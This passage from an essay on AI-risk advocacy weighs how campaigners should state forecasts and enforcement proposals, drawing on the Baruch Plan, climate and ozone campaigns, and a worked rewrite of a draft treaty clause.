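Dates are a harder problem, because governments need to know how urgent a danger is. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at about 20 per cent that within a year misaligned AI would kill or enslave people, or otherwise stop them from living normally (Wennerberg, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, 2026). Even if that figure is exactly right, there is an 80 per cent chance that nothing of the kind will have happened by November 2027, and opponents will then be able to quote the forecast against him. A sound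 warning about an unlikely disaster will usually look like a false alarm afterwards. Advocates can best protect themselves by giving the probability in the same sentence as the date, as Shlegeris did. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, by AI Impacts, cites research suggesting that the public does not trust experts less for stating their uncertainty in numbers.

A fixed threshold can cause the same trouble as a date. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a career climate campaigner, describes how many people came to see the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The essay describes a similar risk in arguments over when AI will reach human level.

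### The case for speaking openly

An advocate who believes a treaty would have to be backed by force could keep quiet about it. That would deny opponents a quotation, but it would also hide a serious drawback of the treaty from the people whose support it needs. If the view came out later, the advocate would be in much the same position as Russell in 1959, explaining an old opinion to people who felt misled. AI Impacts thinks that being caught in dishonesty damages trust more than being honest clumsily, and sees no harm in telling policymakers both what is politically realistic and what one would ideally want. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum discussion, one commenter similarly argues that experts who play down vaccine side effects to avoid helping sceptics end up less trusted.

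Cautious wording can also make a warning hard to believe. Wennerberg, who takes no position on whether the danger is real, found it strange that researchers could describe possible extinction in calm, heavily qualified prose. He thinks most people who believed this would be frantic, so the calm makes outsiders doubt that the researchers mean it. Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, gives the opposite advice in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Abrams argues that a sense of approaching doom makes people more willing to take extreme action, and cites the man accused of firebombing Altman's home.

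Neither of them measured anything. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans, about 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so apocalyptic belief by itself explains very little violence. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since an advocate can sound frightened and still say plainly that nobody should hurt anyone.

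Mild proposals are not much safer from attack either. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. Some investors told start-up founders that the bill could send them to prison, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. AI Impacts draws a related lesson from two defeats for American environmentalists, a 1993 tax on the energy content of fuels and the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997. Neither was drastic, but each was badly designed or had no chance in the Senate, and politicians found them easy to rally against.

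People who make drastic proposals can also suffer surprisingly little for it. Russell became president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament despite his earlier statements. Scott Alexander points out in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Ehrlich won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize in 1990 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2012. Alexander contrasts him with Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics, who died before others carried out most of the forced sterilisations in its name. University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020.

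Alexander's essay, which never mentions AI, is mostly a dialogue about whether an atrocity should discredit the ideas behind it. One character argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong, because he sincerely expected a catastrophe and took his case to governments, which are entitled to make such decisions. Alexander rejects this conclusion but admits he finds the argument hard to answer. He agrees with another character that an atrocity should rarely make opinions unsayable, because a society that bans opinions loses its ability to correct its mistakes. That is a good argument against punishing people for discussing enforcement, but it does not make every proposal wise. Alexander also blames Ehrlich for millions of forced sterilisations with more confidence than the evidence allows.

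### What writers on AI have taken from the Baruch Plan

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied attempts between 1944 and 1951 to control atomic energy, looking for lessons about technologies such as AI. They found that plans that would normally look naive or extreme can become official policy if the technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. The Lilienthal scheme of 1946, which Baruch adapted, would have given an international authority ownership of the world's uranium mines and nuclear-fuel plants. Scientists campaigned for it, and much of the public took it seriously.

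Preventive war did not gain acceptance in the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe report that officials never fully explored an alternative called an "atomic league", because it emphasised preventive war, which the public disliked. This suggests that a proposal can be very ambitious without alienating people, provided it does not involve starting a war. But they also mention a 1947 poll in which most Americans were willing to start an atomic war, so the norm against starting a war may have been weaker than officials believed.

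Baruch's mistake bears more directly on advocates. The Lilienthal scheme had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and told the American public that this was essential. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, answered that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by declaring war. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch may have praised the no-veto rule so much that he left himself little room to compromise on it. This probably didn't change the outcome, since they also conclude that Stalin was unlikely to accept any international control. But a campaigner who makes punishment the centrepiece of a treaty could easily be left with just as little room to compromise.

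Other writers draw different lessons from the same failure:

- Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that the history of radical nuclear plans helps writers to put equally bold ideas about AI up for discussion. She also reports a warning from one of those works, that rivals will reject any treaty that seems to lock in one country's lead.
- Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly.
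- ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, by a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty and that treaties should make this politically easier.

A single failed negotiation cannot show which of them is right. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the period amounts to one observation. Their paper is also among the 43 that Hatz reviewed, so her findings do not independently confirm theirs.

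### The climate movement as a model

Writers who look to the climate movement disagree about whether AI risk advocates should try to build a mass movement. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that they should, because the climate campaign had plenty of crises and ideas but for years lacked people to keep up the pressure. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that advocates would unleash forces they cannot control. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes one such problem, in which OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had allegedly made, and both Stop AI and PauseAI had to issue statements condemning violence.

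Leicht's worry is serious, because a larger movement has more members whose words opponents can attribute to the whole movement. But a small movement has the same problem if one member is famous enough. Critics treated Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal as the policy of all AI risk advocates, even though he had no mass movement behind him.

AI Impacts is more concerned about political alliances. It argues that American environmentalists made their cause partisan by working closely with Democrats and neglecting Republicans who might have helped. As late as 1995, it says, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. If that is right, the choice of allies probably did more harm than any alarming statement. AI Impacts cautions, however, against relying too much on one movement's history.

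### Where the comparison breaks down

Most proposals to limit AI would restrain companies and governments, whereas population control acted on people's bodies. A government can lift a ban on a large training run if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but sterilisation is often irreversible. Delaying AI would also harm people if it held back new medicines, but the state would not choose who was harmed or operate on them by force.

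Strict proposals still restrict what individuals may do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The treaty would ban some AI research, as well as teaching or publishing it, and would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips would soon fail without such restrictions.

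Some simple arithmetic supports them. Their treaty would require any group of more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, an equally strict limit would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. An opponent of the treaty could truthfully say that its proponents want to keep track of scientists' jobs, and this seems more likely to cause lasting resentment than closing a data centre.

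Force is also less unusual in arms control than compulsory sterilisation was in family planning. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that treaty members may need to use military force against a country that persists in rejecting a ban. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that governments sometimes bomb facilities they consider too dangerous, but no treaty authorised it. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Force therefore backs some arms control in practice, but a treaty that openly permits members to attack would still be unusual.

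People other than campaigners also discuss sabotaging AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and they call this sabotage "preventive". Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplied data to AI developers.

Perhaps the largest difference is that people who build AI voice the fear themselves, whereas oil companies spent much of the 1990s disputing warnings about the climate. According to Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in New Delhi that he believes the head of every main AI company wants to "disarm", but that none of them can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. These warnings from insiders make it harder to dismiss the danger as an outsider's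 fantasy, though Ball suspects that such talk flatters the industry. The technology critic Paris Marx roughly agrees with Ball, according to Wennerberg.

### Remembered alarms and forgotten ones

Russell, Ehrlich and the climate campaigners are a biased sample, because people remember them partly for the trouble their statements caused. Nobody has counted the shocking proposals that people forgot, so these cases can show how opponents exploit such proposals but not how often they do.

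Lists of failed warnings have a related bias. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets AI beside the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted disasters that never came. It includes a pundit's 2019 forecast that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer to the truth than the list implies.

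The ozone layer is a useful comparison because the warning about it led to strict rules. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

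In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Later amendments turned the cut into a near-total phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Republican congressmen in the United States introduced bills in 1995 to repeal or delay the phase-out, but none passed. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

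The ozone campaign succeeded without a drastic proposal, which fits the advice to avoid one. But moderate wording may not be why it succeeded, because the campaign had other advantages. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, they could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and satellites could show the public the ozone hole. AI also has few leading developers, but nothing can replace the most capable systems, and the possible gains from them are enormous. Still, the ozone case shows that a frightening warning can lead to a strict treaty, backed by trade restrictions, without lasting damage to its supporters.

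### Rewriting an enforcement clause

Suppose that an advocacy group publishes a draft treaty with this invented clause:

> The parties shall take all necessary measures, including military action, to stop any state from training a prohibited AI system, once inspectors have confirmed the training and sanctions have failed.

An opponent could write that the group demands "military action, to stop any state from training" AI. The quotation is word for word and needs no ellipsis, but it loses the inspectors, the sanctions and the word "prohibited". The group could make this harder by rewriting the clause:

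> Once inspectors have confirmed that a state is training a prohibited AI system, the parties shall impose sanctions on it. If the training continues for 60 days, any party may ask the UN Security Council to authorise force. This treaty gives no party the right to use force without that authorisation.

The conditions now come first, and every sentence that mentions force also limits it. The group can use the last sentence as a short answer to anyone who says the treaty would let countries bomb whomever they liked.

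The rewrite also changed the policy. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could never use the new clause to authorise force against the countries most able to build a superintelligence. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for much the same reason. Sixty days might also be long enough to finish the training. If members of the group believe the parties should attack anyway, they have to say so, or the milder clause will conceal their view.

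Scher and colleagues' treaty lets a member attack AI facilities in any country, including one that never signed, without the Security Council's permission. It includes many safeguards. Force must be a last resort, the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and nobody may use the treaty to seize territory. But members can skip sanctions in an emergency, and the article's opening paragraph says that they may need "to take drastic actions". Opponents could quote that phrase for years. The treaty also calls such attacks pre-emptive, although an attack on a country still years away from a superintelligence would be preventive. Scher and colleagues could change both phrases without changing the policy.

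Opponents can write that the treaty could lead to a war over computers however it is worded, because that is true of both versions. Another advocate could still give a blunter account in an interview, which opponents would then attribute to the group. A government might also cite a treaty's purpose while ignoring its procedure. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without new authorisation from the Security Council, citing the Council's earlier resolutions on weapons that turned out not to exist.
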